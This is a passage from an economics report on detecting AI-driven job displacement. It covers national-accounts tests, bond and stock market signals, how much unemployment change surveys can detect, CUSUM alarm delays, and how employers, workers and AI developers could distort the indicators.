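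Automated use is the most promising of these measures because it is close to measuring substitution of AI for workers and has some relation to employment. Researchers could test it by ranking occupations now by their volume of automated use, publishing the ranking, and checking whether employment falls most in the highest-ranked occupations over the next two years. They should also rank the same occupations by AI hours and exposure scores, and include recent employment growth as a comparison. If automated use predicted employment no better than the trend already visible in 2026, it would add nothing to the payroll data.

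## Do economy-wide statistics and financial markets give any warning?

If AI replaced labour in much of the economy, the effects would eventually show up in the national accounts, and investors might anticipate them sooner. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus devised tests of whether the US economy was nearing a point at which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply.

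### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's answer depends on how easily machines can take the place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with a constant σ, income divides between the owners of capital and workers as follows:

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

L is the amount of labour, c is a constant, and K is capital adjusted for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts double. Nordhaus's simulation sets σ at 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. If K doubles and L stays the same, a capital share of 40% rises to 43%. With a σ of 0.8, the share would fall to 36%.

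When σ is above 1, a growing share of income goes to computers as they improve, firms shift their investment towards them, and output growth accelerates. In Nordhaus's simulation, which assumes that capital improves by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Average wages also rose ever faster, even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero. But the simulation treats all workers as alike, and Nordhaus notes that if machines could fully replace one group of workers, that group's wages or employment would collapse while other workers prospered. National averages could therefore look healthy even if some occupations suffered severe displacement.

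Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. Productivity growth, wage growth, the ratio of capital to output, capital's share of income and computing's share of capital should all rise, and the price of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. A seventh test concerned consumer demand. In data up to about 2013, only the tests of capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were positive. If those two shares kept rising at the same pace, economic growth would take roughly a century to reach 20% a year.

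### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a tracker modelled on Nordhaus's work. It tests for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. AI could displace millions of office workers without causing growth on that scale, so a reading of "no evidence" does not rule out serious displacement.

The tracker has 12 US indicators. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three signs from Nordhaus (2021), the journal version of the paper: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because, in theory, the ratio could move either way. It may rise at first, as firms accumulate capital before it automates much work, and fall later, as each unit of capital produces more.

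The table compares the May 2026 reading with the update of 1 July.

| Evidence of transformation | May | July | Indicators in July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 2 | 2 | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | 3 | 4 | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and other information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
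| None | 7 | 6 | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The supply-chain measures track how much of a product's price ends up with owners of capital. Suppose that $30 of the price of a $100 computer goes to the manufacturer's staff, $20 to the manufacturer's owners and $50 to suppliers. If 60% of the suppliers' $50 eventually goes to capital, capital receives $50 in total, or 50% of the price. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without human labour. In electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

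To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the series would have fluctuated after 2019 if the trend had stopped at its 2010 level. If the latest one-year average reaches the 80th percentile of these simulations, it counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and if it reaches the 95th, as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against a transformation.

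If 12 independent series had stayed around their 2010 levels, an average of 2.4 would reach the 80th percentile by chance, and there would be a 46% chance that at least one reached the 95th. Six of the 12 indicators reached the 80th percentile in July, which chance would not easily explain. But the indicators are not independent, since three of those six measure software or computing equipment.

### An old trend as new evidence

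The capital share shows the main weakness of these rules. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades this indicator as strong evidence, even though it describes the rise as a "long-running upward trend". Nordhaus had already estimated that the share was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by almost 0.5 points after 2000.

Even the slower of these rates could produce a strong grade. If the simulations have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95th percentile is about 2.5 points above the 2010 level. A share that kept rising by 0.2 points a year would cross that line in 2022, and from then on the tracker would show strong evidence even without generative AI.

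The lab chose this rule because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. This makes some sense for Nordhaus's singularity, since the capital share in that model rises for decades before growth explodes. For an early warning, it would be better to extend the old trend and check whether the capital share has risen above it. The other strong indicator has the same problem, since intellectual property, which includes software and research, had already grown from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012.

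The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to machines. Nordhaus counted all income other than employees' pay as capital income, including mineral royalties and the income of the self-employed, so higher oil prices could raise the share.

### Late figures and data centres

Productivity figures come late because they require data on both output and hours worked, and a revision to either changes the result. The benchmark revision lowered the job count for March 2025 by 0.5%. If estimated hours were lowered in proportion and output stayed the same, productivity growth of 1.5% over the year would become about 2%. A revision could therefore create or remove what looks like the start of an AI boom. Nowcasts of GDP would save some time, but their usual errors are about as large as the change they would need to detect.

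The tracker's one-year average adds further delay. If productivity growth jumped by 2 percentage points and stayed there, the average would rise by only half a point in the first three months. Three of the indicators also use the government's detailed figures on the stock of equipment and software, which are annual.

Building data centres can raise several of the indicators before AI replaces any workers. Suppose companies spend an extra $100 billion on data centres, $60 billion of it on imported equipment. GDP rises by $40 billion, computing's share of the capital stock grows, construction creates jobs, and electricity use rises once the data centres are running. A tracker that simply added up positive indicators would count one investment boom as several independent signs of transformation.

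### Should interest rates rise?

Bond prices change every day and need no revision. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to accelerate growth greatly or to cause human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. A common approximation is

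r = ρ + γg + p − ½γ²s²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. The term p is the yearly probability of an event that makes savings worthless, and s is uncertainty about growth, which makes people save more as a precaution. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds 6 percentage points to the interest rate. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one percentage point.

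In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Interest rates have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

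Under the simple theory, this means the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to reduce growth expectations, so economists have proposed other explanations.

One explanation is that the gains may go mostly to shareholders. Households that rely on wages and safe bonds could then expect to become poorer, and would save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Another, which Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Kung and colleagues, is that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, also questions whether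 lower yields mean lower growth expectations.

Rates could also rise for reasons other than expected growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine how much AI labour each controls. In the model, this competition raises interest rates.

The type of model may matter too. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Because AI could push interest rates up or down in so many ways, neither a rise nor a fall would be a usable warning of displacement. A fall would be especially ambiguous, because yields also fall when investors fear an ordinary recession and buy safe bonds.

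### The software sell-off of February 2026

Share prices can at least show which firms investors think AI will affect. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, to particular kinds of work. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reports that some investors saw the plugins as a replacement for widely used business software. CNN (2026) reported that a fund tracking software companies fell 5.69% on 3 February. Thomson Reuters fell 15.83%, its largest one-day fall on record, and LegalZoom fell 19.68%. Two days later, a new Claude model that could do financial analysis made financial-service shares fall (Semafor, *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work*, 2026).

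Prices moved within days, but that did not mean customers had cancelled their software or anyone had lost a job. The research firm Gartner called predictions of the death of business software "premature", according to Fortune (2026). *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares fell sharply again later that month, then partly recovered when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the same companies.

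A small study of that later episode shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares 31 firms around 24 February. Companies that maintain older computer systems, which is work AI might take over, did 2.6 percentage points worse, a difference just short of statistical significance. Trading in their shares roughly doubled, but so did trading in the comparison group of software and infrastructure firms.

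The size of a fall in a share price does not show how likely investors think a loss is. If they thought AI could halve a company's value, a 16% fall would mean they had raised the probability of that loss by 32 percentage points. If they thought AI could reduce the value by only 20%, the same fall would mean a rise of 80 points. The loss might also be many years away, because a share price reflects all future profits.

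Prices of AI shares can rise even when investors have not become more optimistic. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that some people buy these shares as insurance against losing their own income to AI, which pushes prices above what expected profits alone would justify.

### Can share prices predict hiring?

A firm's share price can rise or fall when AI replaces its workers. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million, labour costs of $60 million and other costs of $30 million, so its profit is $10 million. If AI lets it produce the same output with 10% less labour, profit rises to $16 million. But if its rivals use AI too and competition forces prices down by 10%, revenue falls to $90 million and profit to $6 million.

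The firm needs 10% less labour in both cases, so the direction of its share price does not show whether it will cut jobs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) cites earlier research which found that, after ChatGPT's release, shares of firms whose staff did more AI-exposed work rose by about 5% relative to others. The paper itself measures how closely each firm's shares follow growth in AI use. Around major model releases, the shares that followed it most closely beat those that followed it least by 1.7% over five days. Existing exposure indices explained less than 2% of the variation in occupation scores derived from these results.

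Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tested whether share prices predict job postings. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of global use. For each listed company, they estimated

share return = α + β × growth in agent use + b × market return + error

over 26 weeks. Agent use here means requests in which the AI operates other software, for example to run code or search a database. A high β means that a company's shares tend to do well in weeks when agent use grows quickly.

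Among 1,784 companies, a β one standard deviation higher predicted 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The researchers also studied Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, on 29 September 2025. A company's β just before the release had no significant relation with its postings in earlier months. Over the six months after the release, growth in postings was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation increase in β, or about 16 fewer postings for a company with the sample's average of 334 a month. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

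This is the best evidence so far that market prices can give advance notice of weaker hiring, but the timing is puzzling. Postings weakened from October, when agents' share of OpenRouter's traffic had risen only from 8.5% to 10.3%, and that share did not pass half until March 2026. Companies may have reduced hiring because they expected agents to be used more widely, or companies with a high β may have been about to slow hiring for other reasons.

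The study also supports separating investment from substitution. Companies whose shares followed overall AI use later increased their capital spending faster, by about 9% per standard deviation. But overall AI use had no significant relation to job postings once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

An alarm based on β would have two limits. Estimates from 26 weekly returns are noisy, so they are more useful for comparing large groups of companies than for judging a single one. The method also measures only differences between companies, so if AI led every company to cut its postings by 10%, β would predict none of the decline.

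## How large must displacement be before the data can show it, and how long does that take?

Most studies of exposed workers of all ages have found no clear displacement. This can mean that AI has displaced few people, or that the data are too noisy to show displacement. Apart from one Danish comparison, the studies below use American data.

### What the studies of all workers found

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tracks changes in the mix of occupations. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of employment in the occupations most exposed to AI should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first report, which found a largely stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according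 to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The occupational mix is fairly insensitive to job losses in a single occupation. If an occupation that makes up 2% of employment lost 5% of its jobs, its share would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

In *AI and Jobs*, a report from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) looked for several kinds of harm to workers exposed to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers did not become more likely to leave the labour force or change occupation, and employment kept growing in the industries that rely on them most.

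These results use the Felten index. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found mostly the same with other exposure measures. But with the Eloundou scores assigned by GPT-4, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to everyone else, and with a similar index based on GPT-3.5 it rose by about 0.3. They consider these differences very small and do not attribute them to AI, but here too the direction of the result depends on the index.

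AI could also displace people without widening the gap. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the highly skilled worker's tasks, and the firm fills the freed time with the duties of one of the less skilled workers. That person loses their job, even though AI can do little of their work. Unemployment then rises in a less exposed occupation, which narrows the gap.

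All of this is consistent with the weak hiring of young workers in ADP's payroll records, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce. *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports no widespread displacement across the economy.

### The one-point threshold

Anthropic used CPS data to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers with no observed exposure, and found no significant change in the gap since ChatGPT's release. Based on the confidence interval, it makes a "ballpark" estimate that it could detect a rise in the gap of about 1 percentage point.

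Anthropic illustrates this with a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. A similar doubling among the most exposed quarter of workers would raise their unemployment from 3% to 6%, a three-point rise that is three times the threshold. In a more extreme case, if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise to 43%, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

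A 1-point rise in the unemployment rate requires a lot of displacement because most people do not stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen use an exit rate of 45% a month, which includes people who find work and people who stop looking. The most exposed quarter contains roughly 40 million workers, so a rate 1 point higher means 400,000 more unemployed people. With 45% of them leaving unemployment each month, employers would have to make an extra 180,000 workers unemployed every month to sustain the rise, or about 2.2 million a year. If displaced workers took longer than average to find new jobs, a smaller number would be enough.

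Many lost jobs also never lead to unemployment. Meng and Chen assume in their calculation that only a quarter do. If so, an average of 2.8% of the jobs lost since ChatGPT's release would have shown up as unemployment at any one time.

The threshold may be somewhat lower than Anthropic suggests. When Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data through January 2026, they estimated that the gap had risen by 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. With that precision, a rise of about half a point would usually be statistically significant. But they also ran the comparison on November 2015 to January 2019, before modern chatbots, and found a rise of 0.31 points. A gap of a few tenths of a point can therefore open for reasons unrelated to language models, and more precise data would not solve this problem.

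An average over the whole period since 2022 is also slow to show a sudden change. Suppose the gap did not change for 36 months and then jumped by 3 points, as in the white-collar recession. The average change would take another 18 months to reach 1 point (3 × 18/54 = 1). A monthly chart would show the jump much sooner, so a warning system should test the monthly readings as they arrive.

### What the null results leave possible

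Meng and Chen ask how much displacement the null results rule out. Their benchmark is full conversion, in which every hour AI saves is cut from paid work. Workers report that each hour of AI use saves them about 0.36 hours. If employers converted all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation whose workers used AI for 10% of their hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

The model behind this is

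change in log employment = −q × a

Here a is the share of an occupation's working hours in which people use AI, and q measures how strongly employment responds. q is 0 if AI use has no effect on employment and 0.36 under full conversion.

Meng and Chen estimated q from a CPS comparison modelled on the Budget Lab's work. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to the less exposed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%. A relative fall of 5.0% corresponds to a q of 0.39, which is their upper bound. If employers had turned every reported hour of saved time into job losses, q would be 0.36, so the data do not exclude even full conversion.

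The margin is narrow, and the result has already changed once. In an earlier run with 499 simulated samples, Meng and Chen removed the pre-pandemic trend and found that the data excluded full conversion. When they increased the number of samples to almost two million, the bound was 0.38 and the data no longer excluded full conversion. A separate comparison, based on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, gives a weaker bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

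The bounds depend on several assumptions:

- An hour of AI use has the same proportional effect on employment in every occupation.
- AI hours are proportional to Anthropic's observed exposure.
- The people who report their AI use and time savings resemble the workers in the employment data.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays the same.
- Displaced workers do not move into less exposed occupations. If they did, employment in the comparison group would rise and the measured effect would be too large.
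- Without AI, employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate.

The assumption about AI hours is probably the weakest, because reported hours match observed exposure poorly. If the slope of 0.23 that Meng and Chen found for broad occupation groups also held for detailed occupations, the two groups would differ much less in AI use, and the upper bound on q would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7. Meng and Chen warn that averages for broad groups cannot establish the pattern within them. They also chose some of their methods, such as the rule for which occupations to include, after seeing the results.

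Larger samples would help only up to a point. Meng and Chen ran a similar analysis on OEWS data for 686 occupations and found that the standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% to exclude full conversion. Much of that error arises because occupations grow and shrink for many different reasons, and it would remain even if the government counted every worker.

Danish data may be more informative. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encourage AI use with those that do not, and Meng and Chen convert this comparison into a ratio of job losses to time saved. At most, about 0.35 hours of employment disappeared for each hour saved. This would rule out a one-for-one loss, but only if all the losses fell on young workers and the additional AI users at encouraging workplaces saved as much time as the average user. The comparison also cannot detect losses that affected both kinds of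 workplace equally.

### Testing the gap month by month

A researcher looking back can choose the period and test it once, but someone monitoring a live series tests it again every month, so chance alone will eventually produce a reading that looks like displacement. Statisticians who study this problem, called sequential change detection, try to detect changes quickly without raising too many false alarms.

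The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever one month's reading is high enough. It works for large changes but wastes information about small ones, because it ignores all earlier readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. For an exposure gap with normally distributed noise, it keeps a running score:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + (δ/σ²)(xₙ − δ/2))

Here xₙ is how far the gap in month n is above its normal level, δ is the size of the rise to be detected, and σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise. The added term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading would be after a rise of δ with how probable it would be without one. A reading above δ/2 raises the score and a lower one reduces it, but the score never falls below zero. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

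The threshold sets the balance between speed and false alarms. If T is the average number of months between false alarms that one is willing to accept, a threshold of ln T is high enough. After a real rise of δ, each month adds δ²/(2σ²) to the score on average, so

detection delay ≈ ln T ÷ (δ²/2σ²)

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this approximation and shows that no other test can do much better when false alarms must be rare. In one example, the average of a series rises by a tenth of the series' standard deviation, which is impossible to see on a chart. CUSUM detects the rise after 60 observations, which would be five years of monthly data. A lower threshold would have detected it sooner, but would have caused a false alarm long before the change.

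The figures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the exposure gap has monthly noise of 0.4 percentage points, and a government agency accepts one false alarm in 20 years, or 240 months. The threshold is then ln 240, or about 5.5. To detect a sudden rise of 1 point, the agency adds (x − 0.5)/0.16 to the score each month, where x is that month's reading in points above normal. If the first reading is 0.2, the score stays at zero. A second reading of 0.9 raises it to 2.5, and a third of 1.1 raises it to 6.25, which is above the threshold and triggers the alarm.

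On average, a sudden rise of 1 point adds about 3.1 a month to the CUSUM total, which reaches the alarm threshold of 5.5 after about two months. A rise of 0.25 points adds only about 0.2 a month, so the alarm takes about 28 months. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the rise, so a rise a quarter as large takes 16 times as long to detect. CUSUM still detects the smaller rise sooner than an alarm based on single readings, which would take about 45 months at the same rate of false alarms.

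Accepting more false alarms doesn't speed up detection much. Allowing one every five years instead of one every 20 cuts the delay for the 0.25-point rise from 28 months to 21. Halving the noise would cut the delay to seven months, but if all the noise came from sampling, that would require a survey four times as large.

The agency also has to decide in advance what size of change to look for. If it tunes the test to a 1-point rise and the gap rises by only 0.25, the average reading lowers the score, and the agency could wait indefinitely. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) analyses a version of the test that tries a range of possible changes and uses whichever fits the recent data best. This version usually needs a higher threshold, because a test that tries many possible changes has more chances to find one in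 noise.

Displacement might build up gradually instead of arriving as a sudden step. Liang and colleagues designed their test for changes that grow over time, such as a new wave of a pandemic. The same reasoning applies to a steady drift. The alarm comes when the information from all the months since the change adds up to the threshold. If the gap widens by d points a month, the information after t months is roughly d²t³/(6σ²), so

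t ≈ (6σ² ln T / d²)^(1/3)

With a drift of 0.05 points a month, this gives 12.8 months, by which time the gap has reached 0.64 points. After six months, nearly half that time, the gap is 0.3 points, less than one month's typical noise, and the score has on average covered only about a tenth of the distance to the threshold.

All these delays assume that the agency knows the normal level of the gap and that this level would stay constant without AI. Meng and Chen's comparison for 2015 to 2019 suggests that it would not stay constant. If the gap can rise by 0.31 points in about three years for reasons other than AI, a test tuned to detect a rise of 0.25 points will raise false alarms much more often than once in 20 years.

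### Publication lag and overlapping samples

The delay so far is measured in months of data and doesn't include the roughly three weeks the agency has to wait for each month's CPS results. This wait can extend the two-month delay to nearly three months for a sudden 1-point rise that begins just after a survey week, but it makes little difference for a slow change.

The CPS's household rotation lengthens the delay, because about three-quarters of the households in one month's sample were also in the previous month's. If a sample includes too many unemployed accountants by chance, most of them will still be in it the next month, so a second high reading is weaker confirmation than it would be with a fresh sample.

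If the agency ignored this overlap, it would get more false alarms than it had planned for, because a run of high readings caused by one unusual sample would look like a lasting change. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which tests designed for independent readings gave seriously misleading results when the readings were correlated.

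Correcting for the overlap makes the test slower. If each month's noise has a correlation of r with the previous month's, and the correlation fades steadily after that, the delay for a small, sudden rise grows by a factor of about

(1 + r)/(1 − r)

With a made-up correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.86, so the 0.25-point rise takes about 52 months to detect instead of 28. A sudden 1-point rise takes only slightly longer than before, because when most households are the same in both months, much of the sampling error cancels out of the change between them, and a large jump is easier to detect.

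Averaging several months would not avoid the problem. A three-month average is less noisy than a single month's reading, but consecutive averages are even more correlated because they share two of their three months.

### Sudden and slow displacement

The table applies the invented figures to several kinds of change, leaving out the publication lag and the overlap between samples. The last column estimates how many extra people would have become unemployed before the alarm, assuming there are 40 million exposed workers and 45% of the unemployed among them leave unemployment each month.

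| Change in the exposure gap | Months until the alarm | Gap at the alarm (points) | Extra people made unemployed by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden rise of 1 point | 2 | 1.00 | 0.6 million |
| Sudden rise of 0.5 points | 7 | 0.50 | 0.7 million |
| Sudden rise of 0.25 points | 28 | 0.25 | 1.3 million |
| Drift of 0.05 points a month | 13 | 0.64 | 1.0 million |
| Drift of 0.02 points a month | 24 | 0.47 | 1.2 million |

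Slower displacement affects more people before the alarm, even though the gap is smaller when the alarm comes. In the third row, only about 100,000 of the 1.3 million are still unemployed at that point. The rest have found other work or stopped looking, so they no longer appear as unemployed in the monthly figures.

The test could miss a single wave of layoffs. Suppose the gap jumps by 1 point and then shrinks by 45% a month as people leave unemployment. Most of the evidence comes from the first two readings. All the months together add about 4.5 to the score on average, which is below the threshold of 5.5, so the agency would probably never get an alarm. The agency might accept a missed alarm if the people had found good jobs, but the gap would shrink just as quickly if they had given up looking for work.

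Anthropic similarly compares the pandemic to trade with China. In 2020, unemployment jumped within weeks and the cause was obvious. Economists still disagree about how many jobs were lost to Chinese imports, even with decades of data. Anthropic thinks the effects of AI may look more like those of trade. If so, better surveys and more detailed data on AI use would shorten the delay, but over the years other economic changes would also affect the same series.

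If AI displaced people as fast as the pandemic did, detection would be easy but would leave little time to act. With the invented noise and a gap that widened by 1 point a month, the alarm would typically come with the second monthly reading, when the gap was 2 points. The agency would receive that reading three weeks later, when the gap was about 2.7 points, almost as large as in Anthropic's white-collar recession.

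## Who could distort the indicators, and how?

A test such as CUSUM allows for random noise, but not for people with a reason to change the readings. Random errors partly cancel out over many months, but a distortion in one consistent direction accumulates, much as real displacement would. Employers, their staff, AI developers, data companies and governments each have motives to distort some of the series. Most of the cases below are American.

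### Employers that blame AI

Employers practise "AI washing" when they blame AI for layoffs they are making for financial reasons, such as poor results or over-hiring during the pandemic. Frank and colleagues also use the term for hiring freezes. Employers usually do this to impress investors, who may prefer a company that is automating to one that hired too many people. In October 2025 Amazon's head of human resources mentioned AI when explaining 14,000 office job cuts. Days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now".

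This affects the best-known count of AI layoffs, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%.

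The rise in AI's share of announced job cuts exaggerates the growth in cuts attributed to AI. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, partly because government cuts fell by 92% (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have risen only to 12%.

The monthly count is also erratic. Employers attributed 6,280 cuts to AI in November 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and 15,341 in March 2026, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports 20,992 for November 2026, more than 16 times October's count, which must therefore have been about 1,300 at most. Improvements in AI alone cannot explain such a large increase in one month.

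A few large announcements can produce such a jump, because the count records planned job cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such an announcement could give early warning because it comes years before some of the jobs disappear, but the company could also change its plans. Even November's count is small compared with the 1.7 million people American employers lay off or discharge in a typical month.

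Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger's chief revenue officer saying that consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI, "not just technology companies". AI may be replacing workers in more industries, or companies in more industries may only be giving it as the reason for layoffs. A year earlier, a Goldman Sachs analysis had found AI's role in layoffs modest and unproven across the wider economy, according to *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

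### Employers that do not mention it

New York's layoff notices show the opposite pattern. Federal and state laws known as WARN Acts require American employers to warn the authorities before many mass layoffs. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must then name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

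No employer in New York ticked the box in almost a year. By early 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. In December 2026 Giella still reported no notice that cited AI.

None of the 162 employers ticked the box for automation. If each had independently had a 2% chance of ticking it, there would have been about a 96% chance of at least one doing so. Employers that file notices therefore almost never report automation, even though it need only have contributed to the cuts. In the same period, companies were telling investors and journalists that AI was behind tens of thousands of job cuts nationally. Companies giving different answers to different audiences would explain this more simply than New York's employers having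 had unusually few such cuts.

A company gains little by telling a labour department that it has automated jobs, and it risks bad publicity and perhaps new obligations. Under the AI layoff disclosure rule that Governor Hochul proposed for New York in January 2025, employers that cited AI would have had to offer the workers training and support (Maurer, 2025, *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*). *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) identifies employers' reluctance as an obstacle. The disclosure form also misses vacancies that employers leave unfilled.

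An early-warning system based only on Challenger's count would have shown AI layoffs more than doubling in 2026, while one based only on New York's notices would have shown none. Neither count measures how far AI is replacing workers, and averaging the two would not fix that.

### Staff who inflate their AI use

Workers have a reason to use AI needlessly if their employer ranks them by how much they use it. Suppose each employee at a firm has a use for 20 AI requests a day, and the firm sets a target of 30. If everyone adds 10 pointless requests to meet the target, the firm's AI use rises by 50% with no extra substitution. Its payments to the AI developer rise too, so revenue data would not reveal the problem.

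Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo inflated a different measure, the number of accounts per customer, which managers and investors had treated as a sign of a healthy business. The bank had set ambitious targets for selling extra accounts to existing customers. Regulators reported in 2016 that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised.

The volume of automated use is one of the more promising indicators, but it is especially vulnerable to padding. The easiest way to use a lot of AI is to leave an agent running on a task nobody needs, and this would appear as automation in the AI developer's records. Records of finished work, such as customer complaints resolved per employee, are harder to inflate because someone outside the firm receives the result.

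### AI developers

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI hold the usage records and decide what to publish and how to classify ambiguous conversations. They have conflicting incentives, because evidence that AI replaces workers helps them sell it to employers and investors but also encourages governments to tax or restrict it.

*Wired* reported in December 2025 that an economist had left OpenAI after warning that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI responded that it had expanded the scope of that research. The dispute concerns which results a company chooses to publish, and does not show that any published figure was wrong. Distortion through selective publication is hard to detect because every released number can be accurate.

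*AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, reviews 28 studies that news articles often cite. It reports that 13 found that AI was causing or would cause significant displacement, 13 reached no firm conclusion, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for any losses. More than half of the first 13 used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity also objects that some of the most cited studies use only data from AI companies. Because TechEquity chose studies for their publicity, the even split is weak evidence of what research as a whole has found, but its concern about relying on a single source with a stake in the results is reasonable.

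The reason to use AI developers' data anyway is that nobody else has them. Government surveys can show whether a firm uses AI, but only the developer can see that customers have moved from asking for advice on invoices to having the AI process them. The companies have also published findings that don't suit their public message. Anthropic's chief executive warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but the company's researchers later found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

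Outside researchers could check the classification by applying their own rules to a random sample of conversations. Privacy would limit how much they could read, and they would still need assurance that the company had drawn the sample honestly.

### Payroll firms and websites

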